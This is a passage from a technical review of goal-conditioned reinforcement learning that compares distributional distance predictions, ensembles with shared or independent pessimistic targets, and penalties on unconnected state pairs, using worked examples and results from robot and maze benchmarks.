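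Adding unreachable goals to the training data is difficult, since no finite number of failed runs proves that a goal is unreachable. A "this far or farther" bin can hold such goals, but Akella points out that the mean is then ill-defined, because the bin has no upper limit. Suppose a risky action reaches the goal in 2 steps 90% of the time and otherwise never does, while an alternative always takes 10 steps. If the last bin counts as 20 steps, the risky action has a mean of 3.8 and looks better than the alternative. If it counts as 100, the mean is 11.8 and the risky action looks worse. The amount of risk accepted therefore depends on the size of the network's output. In both cases, the risky action's 90% quantile is 2 steps and its 95% quantile falls in the last bin.

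Akella predicts a separate probability for each number of steps, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. For each number of steps H, the network takes a state, an action and a goal, and estimates the probability that the goal is the state reached H steps later rather than a random state from the data. If its output is C, the ratio C/(1 − C) estimates how many times more likely the agent is to be at the goal after H steps than a random draw from the data is to be that goal. For example, an output of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. The goal's frequency in the data doesn't depend on the action, so ranking actions by this ratio ranks them by their probability of putting the agent at the goal after H steps. The policy maximises the sum of the ratios, with later steps discounted, and a final bin covers all later times.

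Akella tested the method on simulated robot arms that reach for a point, push a block or move an object between bins. On three of the tasks, he compared it with counted distances. Fitting a single number worked only on the easiest task and fitting a distribution that sums to 1 worked on none, while the new method learned all three. It also beat the strongest earlier contrastive method by 24% on one pushing task and by 20% on moving an object between bins.

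Part of this gain may come from the larger output. On the pushing task, giving the older contrastive method the same 21 outputs improved its success by 10%, and the new training objective added another 7%. In a second pushing task, 11, 21, 51 and 101 bins gave similar results. These environments are deterministic, although the policy's actions are random and a badly pushed block can fall off the table. Support for the method in environments with random outcomes therefore comes more from the small worked examples than from the robot experiments.

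Maximising the chance of being at the goal also only weakly encourages the agent to get there quickly. In a simulated driving task, the method succeeded in 85% of runs and took 37.5 steps on average. A standard method with a reward for progress succeeded in every run and took 20.1 steps, close to the 18.5 steps taken by a planner that knew the car's true dynamics.

### Learning from unfinished attempts

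Bohlinger and Peters account for failures by training on attempts that did not reach the goal. The counted distance in ChronoSRL cannot distinguish between two actions that both take 200 steps when they succeed, even if one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%.

The distribution over distances comes from a "hazard head", an output taken unchanged from an earlier method called survival reinforcement learning. The hazard at step t is the probability that the agent reaches the goal at that step, given that it has not reached it earlier. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving at each step so far gives the probability that the agent has not yet reached the goal. Medical researchers use the same statistics for patients who are still alive when a study ends, because only a minimum survival time is known for them.

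Suppose four of ten attempts arrive at step 2 and the other six do not arrive within the 1,000-step observation window. The counted distance is 2. The hazards that best fit all ten attempts are 0.4 at step 2 and zero at every other step, which leaves a 60% chance of no arrival.

ChronoSRL converts the hazards into the expected number of steps spent waiting, with a discount of 0.999 and a maximum of 1,000 steps. An arrival after 200 steps counts as 181 discounted steps, and a failure counts as 632. The action that works 90% of the time has an expected wait of 0.9 × 181 + 0.1 × 632, or about 226 discounted steps, compared with about 587 for the action that works 10% of the time. The 1,000-step window still determines how heavily a failure counts, much like the last bin in Eysenbach and colleagues' network.

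The predicted probabilities can differ from true success rates because training does not use a fair sample of attempts. In 85% of the examples, the goal is a later state from the same run, so the agent always reached it. Only 10% use a random state from the window. If a given goal were equally likely to come up either way, an action that succeeds in 10% of attempts would appear to succeed in about 51% of its training examples, and one that succeeds in 90% would appear to succeed in 99%. The actions are still ranked correctly, but the unreliable one looks much safer than it is. Naderian and colleagues modify their relabelling in stochastic environments to correct for this kind of bias. ChronoSRL also has a pessimistic bias, because it counts an unfinished attempt as lasting the full 1,000 steps even when the recording stops earlier.

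Acting on the distance alone failed in every task where Bohlinger and Peters tried it. They scored each method by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent at the goal, averaged over training. In two ant mazes, ChronoSRL scored 682 and 801, while a version that acted on the distance alone scored 70 in both. ChronoSRL also predicts how long the agent will stay at the goal, but removing that prediction left the scores at 681 and 801, so the hazard head accounts for nearly all of the difference in these mazes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failed attempts, because the distance also has errors from a training term that pushes apart states from different trajectories, some of which may actually be close.

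A distribution over first arrival times contains no information about what happens after arrival. In an experiment with a humanoid, removing the prediction of time at the goal lowered the score from 541 to 286, because the humanoid often arrived with too much momentum and fell.

The hazard head also needs examples in which the agent makes progress. On two arm tasks where the goal is an object's position, the object rarely moved, so most relabelled goals were already satisfied at the start. Only 3 to 4% of the training examples had an arrival time above zero, compared with 9 to 34% in the walking and maze tasks. Agents trained with ChronoSRL or the survival method it builds on spent fewer than 100 steps per episode at the goal, while those trained with contrastive methods spent several hundred.

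### Value distributions in robot systems

Recent robot systems use a similar output. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, trains a value network alongside a large model that produces the robot's actions. *ViVa* (2026) follows this design for its baseline, which sorts each situation into one of 201 bins of return. With a fixed penalty per step, the bins correspond to ranges of remaining steps. The baseline's data include 150 successful and 50 failed attempts per task from the first round of collection, and 100 successful and 50 failed attempts from the second. *ViVa*'s own method instead uses a video-generation model that predicts the value together with the robot's future joint readings.

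These systems make little direct use of the spread. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, the robot's policy receives a yes-or-no signal based on the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the value network predicted. This signal cannot distinguish an action that is reliably good from one that is good only on average.

### Narrow and wrong on a new pair

A distribution learned this way describes how much outcomes varied in the training data, so its spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty. For a pair unlike any in the data, the network still outputs probabilities, which depend on whichever training pairs the new one most resembles.

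Suppose a planner sees only camera images, and a state and a goal on opposite sides of a wall look like two neighbouring spots in an open room. Using the five bins from before, the network might output (0, 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0). The mean is 1.05 steps, the 95% quantile is 1, and the probability of arriving within 3 steps is 100%. Even with the cautious summaries, the planner would accept the false shortcut through the wall, because the distribution itself is wrong. A jump through a random teleporter, however, correctly gets a wide distribution even when the data covers it well. A planner that avoided wide distributions would therefore reject the jump and keep the path through the wall.

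Eysenbach and colleagues train several networks because they found that a single one can still produce wormholes for pairs it did not see in training. ChronoSRL's hazard head has little training data for such pairs. Its training leaves out pairs that match a state with a goal from another example, because no recording shows how long that journey would take.

The tests of these distributions mostly use familiar states. Akella describes his predictions as well calibrated, based on plots for pairs 5 and 10 steps apart and on 1,000 states that a trained policy visited. Bohlinger and Peters compared predicted and actual waiting times in two ant mazes and found a rank correlation of 0.99, with predictions typically 11 to 16% too long. But those runs began at the standard start and followed the trained policy, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the predictions are for pairs of states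 that no run has connected.

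## Training an ensemble and combining its predictions

Training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights is one way to detect false shortcuts between states that never occurred together in training. The networks tend to agree on pairs the data cover but may extrapolate differently to other pairs, so disagreement suggests that the data do not determine the distance.

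Eysenbach and colleagues trained three networks with no shared weights, using the same data and loss. They describe this as an approximation to the bootstrap, a statistical method that normally refits a model to resampled versions of its data. This method is unrelated to bootstrapped training targets. Other researchers use between two and several dozen networks. *VaDar* (2026), for example, trains ten goal-conditioned value networks by default.

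The number of networks matters less than what they have in common. Networks that share layers or training targets can make the same mistakes, and a mistake they all make doesn't cause them to disagree.

### Combining the predictions

A planner needs one distance for each pair, so it must combine the networks' outputs. It can use their mean, their maximum, or their mean plus β standard deviations, where a larger β gives a more cautious estimate.

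Suppose a planner keeps only edges with a predicted distance of at most 5 steps, and three networks predict 3, 11 and 16 steps between two rooms separated by a wall. With the first network alone, the planner would keep this false shortcut. Combining the predictions by taking their mean (10) or maximum (16) removes it. But if the networks make similar errors and predict 3, 4 and 4, the mean is 3.7 and the maximum is 4, so the planner keeps the shortcut either way.

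| Predictions | Mean | Maximum | Mean + 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 11, 16 | 10 (reject) | 16 (reject) | 15.4 (reject) |
| 2, 3, 7 | 4 (keep) | 7 (reject) | 6.2 (reject) |
| 3, 4, 4 | 3.7 (keep) | 4 (keep) | 4.1 (keep) |

The maximum predicted distance is large if even one network predicts a large distance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to safety costs, where underestimates are also the dangerous errors. It uses the highest cost predicted by any network, so a single underestimate cannot make an action look safe.

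The maximum also becomes more cautious as networks are added, even if their disagreement stays the same. According to *UNIQ* (2026), if N networks' value predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their minimum lies on average c(N)·σ below the mean, where c(N) grows roughly as the square root of log N. For distances, the maximum lies equally far above the mean. The factor c(N) is about 0.85 for three networks, 1.5 for ten and 2.3 for 64. If the user instead takes the mean plus β standard deviations, they can add networks to measure the disagreement better without changing the amount of caution.

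Taking the mean can also be a good defence against false edges, because independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier example of a million pairs that are truly 20 steps apart, one network produced about 1,350 false edges at a cutoff of 8 steps. Averaging three networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation from 4 steps to 2.3, so the mean would produce 0.1 false edges on average, and the maximum even fewer. But if half of the error variance is common to all three networks, the mean would produce about 120.

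The two rules differ more in their effect on correct edges. Suppose a hop truly takes 4 steps, the cutoff is 5 and the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 step. The hop passes the cutoff 84% of the time with a single network, 96% with the mean of three and 60% with the maximum of three. So taking the maximum can remove hops that the planner needs, while averaging makes the planner more likely to keep them.

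### What an ensemble added to a graph planner

Eysenbach and colleagues found that, in simulated houses, the ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away. They had expected distant goals to benefit most because they added the ensemble to stop the planner from treating distant states as neighbours.

In the main text, they call ensembles "crucial" for making graph search work on images, but in the caption of the ablation figure they describe a "moderate" increase in success. The measured gain fits the caption better. The ensemble was also clearly less important than the distributional output, without which the planner failed.

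They were surprised to find little difference between the mean and the maximum. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that either rule removes nearly all the false edges if the errors are mostly independent. They used three networks and a cutoff of 3 steps, so the result may not hold for larger ensembles, where the maximum gives more pessimistic estimates.

To speed up training, Eysenbach and colleagues also tried sharing the early convolutional layers, which extract features from the images, across the networks. The networks' predictions became highly correlated and the false shortcuts returned. This would happen if the shared layers produced nearly the same features for two different rooms, because every network would then receive the same misleading input and its separate final layers could not tell the rooms apart.

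The pointwise combination of cumulative distributions, which worked poorly, is more cautious than taking the maximum of the means. Suppose one network predicts exactly 2 steps, and another predicts 1 step or 9 steps with equal probability. Their means are 2 and 5, so the maximum is 5. The pointwise combination takes the lower probability of having arrived by each step, which gives an even chance of 2 or 9 steps and a mean of 5.5. The combined mean is never below the highest individual mean. Eysenbach and colleagues don't explain the poor results, so it isn't clear whether the extra caution caused them.

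Planners other than graph search also exploit errors in this way. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) uses a controller that optimises a short sequence of actions and relies on a learned value for everything after it. Such a controller immediately exploits errors in the learned value, so the method trains several value outputs. It estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between these outputs and between their gradients, which determine the direction in which the controller changes its actions.

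### Shared and independent training targets

When computing bootstrapped targets, each network can use its own estimate of the next state's distance, or all the networks can use one combined estimate.

With independent targets, each network learns to predict one step plus its own estimate of the distance from the next state to the goal. The planner or policy applies caution after training, for example by using the mean plus one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. With a shared pessimistic target, every network learns to predict one step plus the ensemble's combined, deliberately lengthened estimate from the next state. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found that most earlier methods used shared targets, but Eysenbach and colleagues describe training their networks in parallel and combining the predictions only before the search.

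A shared target adds caution at every step of a route. For example, a route might have 50 steps, and each of three networks might make an independent error with a standard deviation of half a step at every state. If the shared target uses the maximum of the three predictions, it grows by about 0.42 steps too much at each state, and the estimate for the whole route is about 71 steps. With independent targets, each network's errors partly cancel along the route. Each network's total has a standard deviation of about 3.5 steps, and the maximum of the three totals is about 53 steps.

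So far the shared target is only too cautious. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that it can also make the final estimate too optimistic. Their proof applies to infinitely wide neural networks, whose behaviour in training has an exact formula, and to a fixed policy. Let e be the part of a network's random starting predictions that training doesn't remove, with one entry for each next state in the data. Let M be a matrix that describes how a change at one state spreads to the others over many rounds of bootstrapping. In terms of distance, the two methods lengthen the average estimate by

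independent targets: √E[(M·e)²]

shared targets: M·√E[e²]

where E is the average over networks, and the squares and square roots apply to each entry separately. With independent targets, each network's errors spread along the route first, and the disagreement between the results is measured at the end. That amount cannot be negative. With shared targets, the disagreement at each state becomes a positive number first, and these numbers then spread through M. Since M can have negative entries, the result can be negative, which shortens the distance.

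Negative entries arise from extrapolation. If a straight line passes through two points, raising the left point lowers the line to the right of the second. Suppose that, in the same way, lengthening the distance at state B by 1 step shortens the network's prediction at state A by 0.75 steps. Suppose also that the networks' remaining errors are independent of each other, with standard deviations of 2 steps at A and 4 steps at B. The shared target adds 4 steps at B, which shortens the prediction at A by 3 steps. The disagreement at A adds only 2 steps, so the pessimistic distance at A is 1 step shorter than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, the standard deviation at A is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 steps, and the estimate becomes longer by that amount.

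To check that this can happen with concrete data, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models instead of neural networks. Each simulation had five episodes of five steps, with random states, actions and rewards. After discarding the runs in which training could diverge, they found 221 in which the shared target raised the value of at least one state-action pair instead of lowering it. The flaw is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, but a run counted even if only one of its 25 pairs was affected, and the random states had no structure, unlike those in a maze.

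The second toy example from Ghasemipour and colleagues is closer to a distance problem. An agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and receives a reward near the right-hand end. The data consist of 40 episodes of random movement, but they removed every transition that touched the middle third of the line. No recorded step crosses this gap, so the data don't connect states on the left to the rewarded region. They trained 64 networks to evaluate a policy that always moves right. In a good ensemble, the networks' predictions should differ little to the right of the gap, increasingly within it, and strongly everywhere to its left, because the policy has to cross the gap from there.

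The networks with independent targets showed this pattern. But the shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound on the value, so this example does not demonstrate the flaw. The amount of disagreement also depended on the networks' parameterisation. In one standard parameterisation, the disagreement became very small as the networks got wider, although the gap in the data was the same. In another, which lets even very wide networks learn features from the data, the expected pattern remained.

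The clearest evidence against shared targets comes from the ant mazes of D4RL, an older offline benchmark in which a four-legged robot must walk from one corner to the opposite corner. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared independent targets with two kinds of shared target, the minimum value and the mean minus one or more standard deviations. Both shared versions failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether they used four networks or 64. Their method, MSG, uses independent targets and beat the best earlier results with either ensemble size, although its code differs from the shared versions by only two lines. The goal in these tasks is fixed, so a good score doesn't show that the ensemble can judge distances to arbitrary goals.

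On walking and running tasks, the shared minimum matched MSG when both used four networks. With 64, the shared minimum became much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's performance stayed the same. This is consistent with *UNIQ*'s formula, since the minimum of 64 values is far more pessimistic than the minimum of four, and a shared target applies that pessimism at every step.

MSG also needed a large β, and its best settings in the ant mazes subtracted 4 or 8 standard deviations from the mean value. With β = 4, the three correlated predictions of 3, 4 and 4 steps would give 5.6 steps, which is enough to reject the false shortcut. But a correct hop with predictions of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 would also get 5.6 steps and be rejected. A large β can therefore compensate for networks that are too similar, but it also removes many useful hops. On some datasets, MSG needed an extra penalty on actions missing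 from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow datasets, since an ensemble trained only on expert behaviour has little basis for predicting what worse actions lead to.

*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that networks trained on shared targets can lose diversity. When its method used four independently trained networks and a pessimistic bound, scores rose by at least 10 points on each of the medium and large ant-maze datasets. The versions without this ensemble scored between 10 and 53.

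Recent methods still use shared targets. *VaDar* forms its target by taking the mean or minimum of its ten networks' predictions separately for each goal, so different networks can set the minimum for different goals. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten networks on a shared target that subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their mean. On OGBench, this multiple is 0.5 for the ant mazes and robot-arm tasks, but 0 for the humanoid mazes, which leaves only the mean. That choice would make sense if pessimism accumulates over long routes, since the humanoid's routes are the longest in the benchmark.

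Researchers can also use the loss to try to keep the networks different. EDAC, an earlier method that *UNIQ* describes, penalises pairs of networks whose values change in the same direction when the action changes. This makes the networks more likely to disagree about actions outside the data. *UNIQ* instead trains its networks for different expectiles, so that some learn a more optimistic value than others. The differences between these networks partly reflect randomness in the outcomes, not just missing data.

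### Penalising disagreement as well as taking the minimum

*Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) proposes Ensemble Std, which adds a penalty for disagreement to a shared target. The method takes the lowest value that any network gives for the next state and then subtracts α times the standard deviation of all the networks' values. For distances, the equivalent target is one step plus the highest predicted distance plus α standard deviations. If three networks predict 8, 10 and 12 steps from the next state, the standard deviation is 1.6, and α = 0.5 gives a target of 13.8 steps. If all three predict 10, the penalty is zero and the target is 11.

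With only two networks, this method is the familiar bound with a slightly larger β. The lower of two values is exactly one standard deviation below their mean (if the variance is computed by dividing by the number of networks), so the method subtracts 1 + α standard deviations from the mean.

Soffair and Katz tested the method on simulated walking and running, not on goal distances. They added it to two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, on six tasks in which the agent could practise freely. With α = 0.2, the average return rose by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. With TD3, more than half of the average improvement came from the ant task, where the return rose from about 3,800 to 6,400. Returns fell slightly on two of the other five tasks and did not change on one. Returns under plain TD3 also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 4,100 on the ant task. The scores are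 averages of the best results from five runs per setting, so a policy that later deteriorated could still score well.

On fixed datasets, they combined the method with an offline version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions. The best average gains were 11.8% on data from untrained agents (α = 1), 4.3% on data from partly trained agents (α = 0.1) and 6.5% on expert data (α = 0.5), so the best amount of caution does not fall steadily as the data improve.

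The penalty also reduced the disagreement between networks during training, which Soffair and Katz interpret as lower uncertainty. But all the networks learn from the same target, so their predictions can converge without becoming more accurate. Soffair and Katz's results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues. Soffair and Katz did not test mazes, where the shared targets had failed, and a shared minimum over a few networks had worked well on walking tasks in both studies.

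### A cautious reward for progress

The same bound can protect an agent whose reward is the reduction in its distance to the goal. Suppose an ensemble estimates the current distance as 10 steps with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance after the next move as 4 steps with a standard deviation of 5. The means alone give a reward of 6. A more cautious reward uses the mean plus β standard deviations for both distances, which gives (10 + β) − (4 + 5β) = 6 − 4β. This reward is 2 when β = 1, zero when β = 1.5, and −2 when β = 2.

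The bound can remove the incentive to enter the corner in the earlier example of a false estimate. Without it, the false distance of 2 steps made the corner worth about 46, compared with 39.5 for walking the 50 steps to the goal. Suppose an ensemble gives a standard deviation of 2 steps at the start, 30 in the corner and 0 at the goal. With β = 1, the bound falls from 52 to 32 when the agent enters the corner, for a reward of 20 and a discounted value of about 19. Walking to the goal is worth about 41 if the bound falls evenly along the way. But if all the networks agreed on the false distance of 2, the bound would make almost no difference.

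The reward should use the same bound before and after the move. A stricter rule would subtract the longest plausible distance after the move from the shortest plausible distance before it. With β = 1, that gives 9 − 9 = 0 for the first example, but an agent that stands still at 10 ± 1 would receive 9 − 11 = −2 at every step. With the same bound for both states, standing still gives zero reward. Without discounting, an agent that returns to its starting point also receives zero total reward, so it cannot collect reward by walking in circles.

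The bound also rewards an agent for moving to states where the standard deviation is lower. With β = 1, moving from a state at 10 ± 5 to one at 10 ± 1 gives a reward of 4, even though the expected distance is the same. The reward therefore favours familiar states as well as states near the goal, which can discourage exploration. The cautious distance can also fall without any movement if further training reduces the standard deviation at a state. To avoid rewarding the agent for this, the distances before and after a move should come from the same version of the networks.

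### The cost in computation

Training N separate networks takes about N times as much memory and arithmetic as training one, although parallel hardware hides part of this for small networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the training speed of networks with three layers of 256 units on a single graphics card. Four networks trained at 64% of the speed of one (about 1.6 times as long), and 64 networks at 11% (about 9 times as long). Conservative Q-learning, a well-known method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, ran at 27% of the speed of one network, less than half as fast as the four networks. With the much larger networks needed for images or language, training N networks would take closer to N times as long as training one.

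A planner also has to query every network. Eysenbach and colleagues' planner stores 1,000 observations, so computing the distances for all million ordered pairs with three networks takes three million predictions. They compute these distances periodically rather than at every step. To choose a new waypoint, the planner then needs only the distances from the current state to each observation and from each observation to the goal, which takes about 6,000 predictions.

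The number of networks worth training depends on the task. In the two large ant mazes, MSG scored 47 and 58 with four networks, and 73 and 71 with 64 networks. On walking and running tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from the larger ensemble. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) similarly found that two networks did about as well as four on two datasets of a simulated running robot. Going from two networks to one can do more harm than going from four to two. In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two existing methods did worse on an ant maze and a robot-arm task when they used one network instead of two. The paper's own method, which forms its training objective differently, uses only one.

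Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ensemble designs that need less compute than separate networks and had worked well for ordinary prediction tasks. The first shares every layer except the last. The second feeds several copies of the input through a single network and reads a separate prediction for each copy. The third gives each member its own small adjustment to a common set of weights. With 64 members, the first design trained at 88% of the speed of a single network, eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. The third design worked best on walking and running. In the ant mazes, however, all three failed with most settings, whether the ensemble had four members or 64.

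## Penalising pairs that the data do not connect

An ensemble cannot reveal a false shortcut if all its networks make the same mistake. Another defence is to train the network to predict a larger distance when no recorded trajectory leads from a state to a goal, whatever it would otherwise predict. But the agent could reach many of these goals by joining two trajectories, and those distances should stay accurate.

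### Labelling other trajectories as far away

The simplest method gives unconnected pairs a made-up label. *ViNG* (Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate distances for an outdoor robot that navigates by camera, using 40 hours of old recordings. The label for two images from the same trajectory is the number of steps between them, capped at 50, and the label for two images from different trajectories is always 50. The network sorts each pair into one of 50 bins, so the last bin means "50 steps or more".

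Shah and colleagues added these far labels because training on same-trajectory pairs alone worked poorly. The planner compares images from different trajectories, sometimes recorded at different times of day, and they suspect that the network did poorly because it had never been trained on such pairs.

The labels are wrong wherever two trajectories come close to each other. Suppose two recordings pass the same bench, and the network has to estimate the distance between two images taken there, 5 steps apart. If 30% of similar training pairs come from a single recording and are labelled 5, while 70% come from two recordings and are labelled 50, the best-fitting prediction has a mean of 36.5 steps. A planner may then lose the short hop it needs to switch between recordings. Wrong labels on longer routes do less damage, because the planner can build those routes from short hops, as long as it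 keeps the ones near the bench.

The labels are wrong more often when the recordings overlap more. If the recordings cover 100 separate places equally, only about 1% of random pairs from different trajectories share a place. In a single maze, the agent could travel between almost any two positions, so a pair's label is right only when the true distance is at least the maximum.

*VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) still uses far labels, giving pairs from different trajectories a distance of 100 steps. Its roughly 3,000 hours of video come from simulated homes, walking tours and several robots, so two random clips rarely show the same place. The network also outputs a confidence c for each pair. The loss treats the error in a label as a draw from a narrow normal distribution with probability c, and from a broad one otherwise. The network can therefore assign low confidence to pairs whose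 labels contradict each other, which reduces the influence of those labels on training.

Contrastive methods do something similar without a fixed label. They shorten the distances between states that occur close together in one trajectory and lengthen the distances between states from different trajectories (Myers et al., 2025).

### Untried actions and chained goals

In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to be pessimistic without ruling out goals on other trajectories. They used recordings made for other purposes to train robot arms to reproduce a goal image. The network's value estimates the probability of reaching the goal. Relabelling turns every recording into a success, so a network can fit the data by giving every action a high value.

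Their method therefore lowers the values of actions that the recordings do not contain. For each recorded state and goal, it samples actions, favouring those with a high current value, and discards any too close to the recorded action. It then trains the values of the rest towards zero. This assumes that an agent that departs from a recording never reaches the goal, unless another recording shows how. Conservative Q-learning has a similar objective but a different motivation.

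Chebotar and colleagues handle goals from other trajectories with a method they call goal chaining, rather than giving them a value of zero, which would be equivalent to labelling them as far. They cut a trajectory at some state and set the reward for its last transition to the network's current estimate of the chance of reaching the new goal from that state. If another trajectory leads from there to the goal, training raises the estimate, and bootstrapping passes the increase back along the first trajectory. Otherwise, the downward push on the values of untried actions should gradually lower the estimate.

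Chebotar and colleagues tested the zero label as a baseline on four simulated tasks. It learned only the easiest, picking up and placing a block, and did worse there than plain imitation. They attribute this to random goals often coming from unrelated scenes, which the network can reject without learning which actions are good. But this baseline also lacked the push on untried actions, so the zero labels may not be the main cause of its failure.

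The real-robot experiments used more than 800,000 training episodes from seven arms. Without goal chaining, success at placing an object in a container fell from 66% to 8%. That version used no goals from other trajectories, so the drop shows that such goals are valuable, but not how much harm it would do to label them as unreachable.

### A penalty on random goals

Ke and colleagues penalise the pairs directly. Their method, conservative goal-conditioned implicit value learning (CGCIVL), starts from the implicit value learning that failed in their stitching tests. To its loss they add the average value of randomly drawn pairs:

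loss = E[ℓ(r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g))] + η · E[V(s, g_rand)]

The first term is the usual expectile regression towards a bootstrapped target. In the second term, s is a recorded state, g_rand is a goal drawn uniformly from the whole dataset, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the loss lowers the values of random pairs, which increases their distances.

In the three-state example, the data contain no path from s3 to the goal, so the pair (s3, g) has no target. Only the penalty changes its value, so even a small η lowers it every round. Once the value of s3 drops below −1, going to s2 is better at s1, and the value of s1 returns to the correct −2.

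A pair with a target settles where the two terms balance. Let α be the share of training goals taken from the state's own trajectory, with the rest drawn at random. For an ordinary squared error with a factor of ½, the best value is

V(s, g) = target − η · p_rand(g) / [α · p_traj(g|s) + (1 − α) · p_rand(g)]

where p_rand and p_traj are the probabilities of drawing g from the whole dataset and from the rest of the state's trajectory. Suppose the dataset has a million states, 100 of them still to come on this trajectory, and α = 0.5. The fraction is about 0.0002 if the goal is one of those 100 states, and 2 if it lies on another trajectory. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on pairs from the same trajectory.

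The penalty does affect reachable goals on other trajectories, because random draws include them too. With η = 0.01, each step counts as 1.02 steps until the agent joins a trajectory that leads to the goal. A route of 100 steps therefore looks at most 2 steps too long, compared with 20 for η = 0.1 and 200 for η = 1. Because the increase stops once the agent joins the goal's trajectory, it can change which route looks shortest, which an equal increase on every step would not do. With η = 1, a detour along the goal's trajectory could be nearly three times as long as a direct route and still look shorter.

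### A ceiling on the distances of connected pairs

Ke and colleagues protect reachable goals from the penalty by using a network whose architecture guarantees the triangle inequality. Suppose one trajectory takes 20 steps from A to B and another takes 25 steps from B to C. If the network predicts those two distances correctly, its predicted distance from A to C cannot exceed 45, however strong the penalty is. An unconnected pair has no chain of recorded steps between its two states, so nothing limits its predicted distance.

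The ceiling is less reliable in a maze with continuous positions, where the first trajectory ends near B and the second starts near B, but not at exactly the same point. The route then includes a small hop between trajectories, which the penalty also lengthens, so the ceiling stays low only if the network places the two points close together. Placing them close together can be harmful if a thin wall separates them. If x and y are on opposite sides of a wall and the network gives them a distance of 1 step, the triangle inequality means that the distance from any a to any b is at most d(a, x) + 1 + d(y, b). One false hop can therefore make many other pairs look too near, but the penalty on any of those pairs also tends to lengthen the false hop.

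### Training with two networks

Intermediate estimates during bootstrapping may violate the triangle inequality, so enforcing it from the start can disrupt learning. Ke and colleagues therefore train two value networks together.

An unrestricted network learns by bootstrapping. A second network, which satisfies the triangle inequality, learns to match the first network's values, and the penalty on random goals applies to this second network. An extra term in the unrestricted network's loss pulls its values for random goals towards those of the second network, so the corrected distances also affect the bootstrapped targets.

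In the implementation, the penalty weakens as a distance grows, and the copying loss ignores errors within a set range. About 80% of the goals used for copying come from the state's own trajectory, so the second network is trained mostly on distances with direct evidence.

The policy also has two levels, a design taken from hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL). The upper level proposes a waypoint some steps ahead, and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. Both levels learn from the unrestricted network.

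### What the guarantees assume

Ke and colleagues prove that, for any margin, a small enough η keeps the values of same-trajectory pairs within that margin of the correct ones. They also prove that, for any η and any margin, some α puts the values of all unconnected pairs below those of the connected pairs by that margin.

Both proofs use the fraction from the formula above. For a goal on the state's own trajectory, the fraction is at most 1 for any α, so the penalty lowers the value by at most η/(1 − γ), which is 1 when η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. For a goal on another trajectory, the fraction is 1/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. One can therefore choose η first, to keep the same-trajectory values accurate, and then raise α until the gap is large enough. The ceiling from the triangle inequality keeps the connected pairs out of the gap.

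These proofs assume that the targets are correct on average, that the network reaches the exact minimum of the loss, and that it obeys the triangle inequality. For a connected pair of states from different trajectories, they also require a chain of states linking them in which each neighbouring pair shares a trajectory. In a continuous maze, few pairs from different trajectories would meet that condition exactly.

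The stitching experiments used α = 0.5, where the fraction for other trajectories is only 2. In the large point maze with stitch data, lowering α improved the results, even though the gap in the proof comes from raising α. A lower α trains the network more on goals from other trajectories, which seems to matter more there than a stronger penalty. The method's success therefore does not test the mechanism in the proof.

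### Results on OGBench

Ke and colleagues compared CGCIVL with six other methods on 27 OGBench datasets, averaging over eight training runs and 50 attempts at each of five goals. The table gives some of the success rates, in percent. GCIVL and GCIQL are the goal-conditioned versions of implicit value learning and implicit Q-learning, and QRL is quasimetric reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | CGCIVL | HIQL | QRL | GCIVL | GCIQL |
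|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 81 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 36 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 34 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cube | 84 | 15 | 5 | 53 | 68 |
| Scene with drawer and window | 77 | 38 | 5 | 42 | 51 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 13 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 95 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 32 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 26 |

HIQL is the most informative comparison for CGCIVL because both use the same kind of two-level policy and implicit value learning. CGCIVL's lead in the point maze, 81% against 0%, is therefore hard to attribute to the hierarchy. Its lead in the ant maze is much smaller.

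Longer training may account for part of the leads with the ant and the humanoid. Ke and colleagues trained their algorithm for two million steps in the ant's giant stitch maze and three million in the humanoid's giant mazes, instead of the usual one million. They don't state whether the other methods had the same extra training. The result for the point is also uncertain, because the standard deviation across the eight runs was 17 percentage points.

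CGCIVL fails most clearly on the 3×3 puzzle, where a robot arm must match a target pattern by pressing buttons that also switch their neighbours. It solved 13% of attempts, while GCIQL solved 95%. The penalty is probably not the main cause, because GCIVL, which has no penalty, solved only 6%. GCIQL may do better because it learns a value for each action rather than only for each state. On the 4×4 puzzle, CGCIVL did slightly better than GCIQL.

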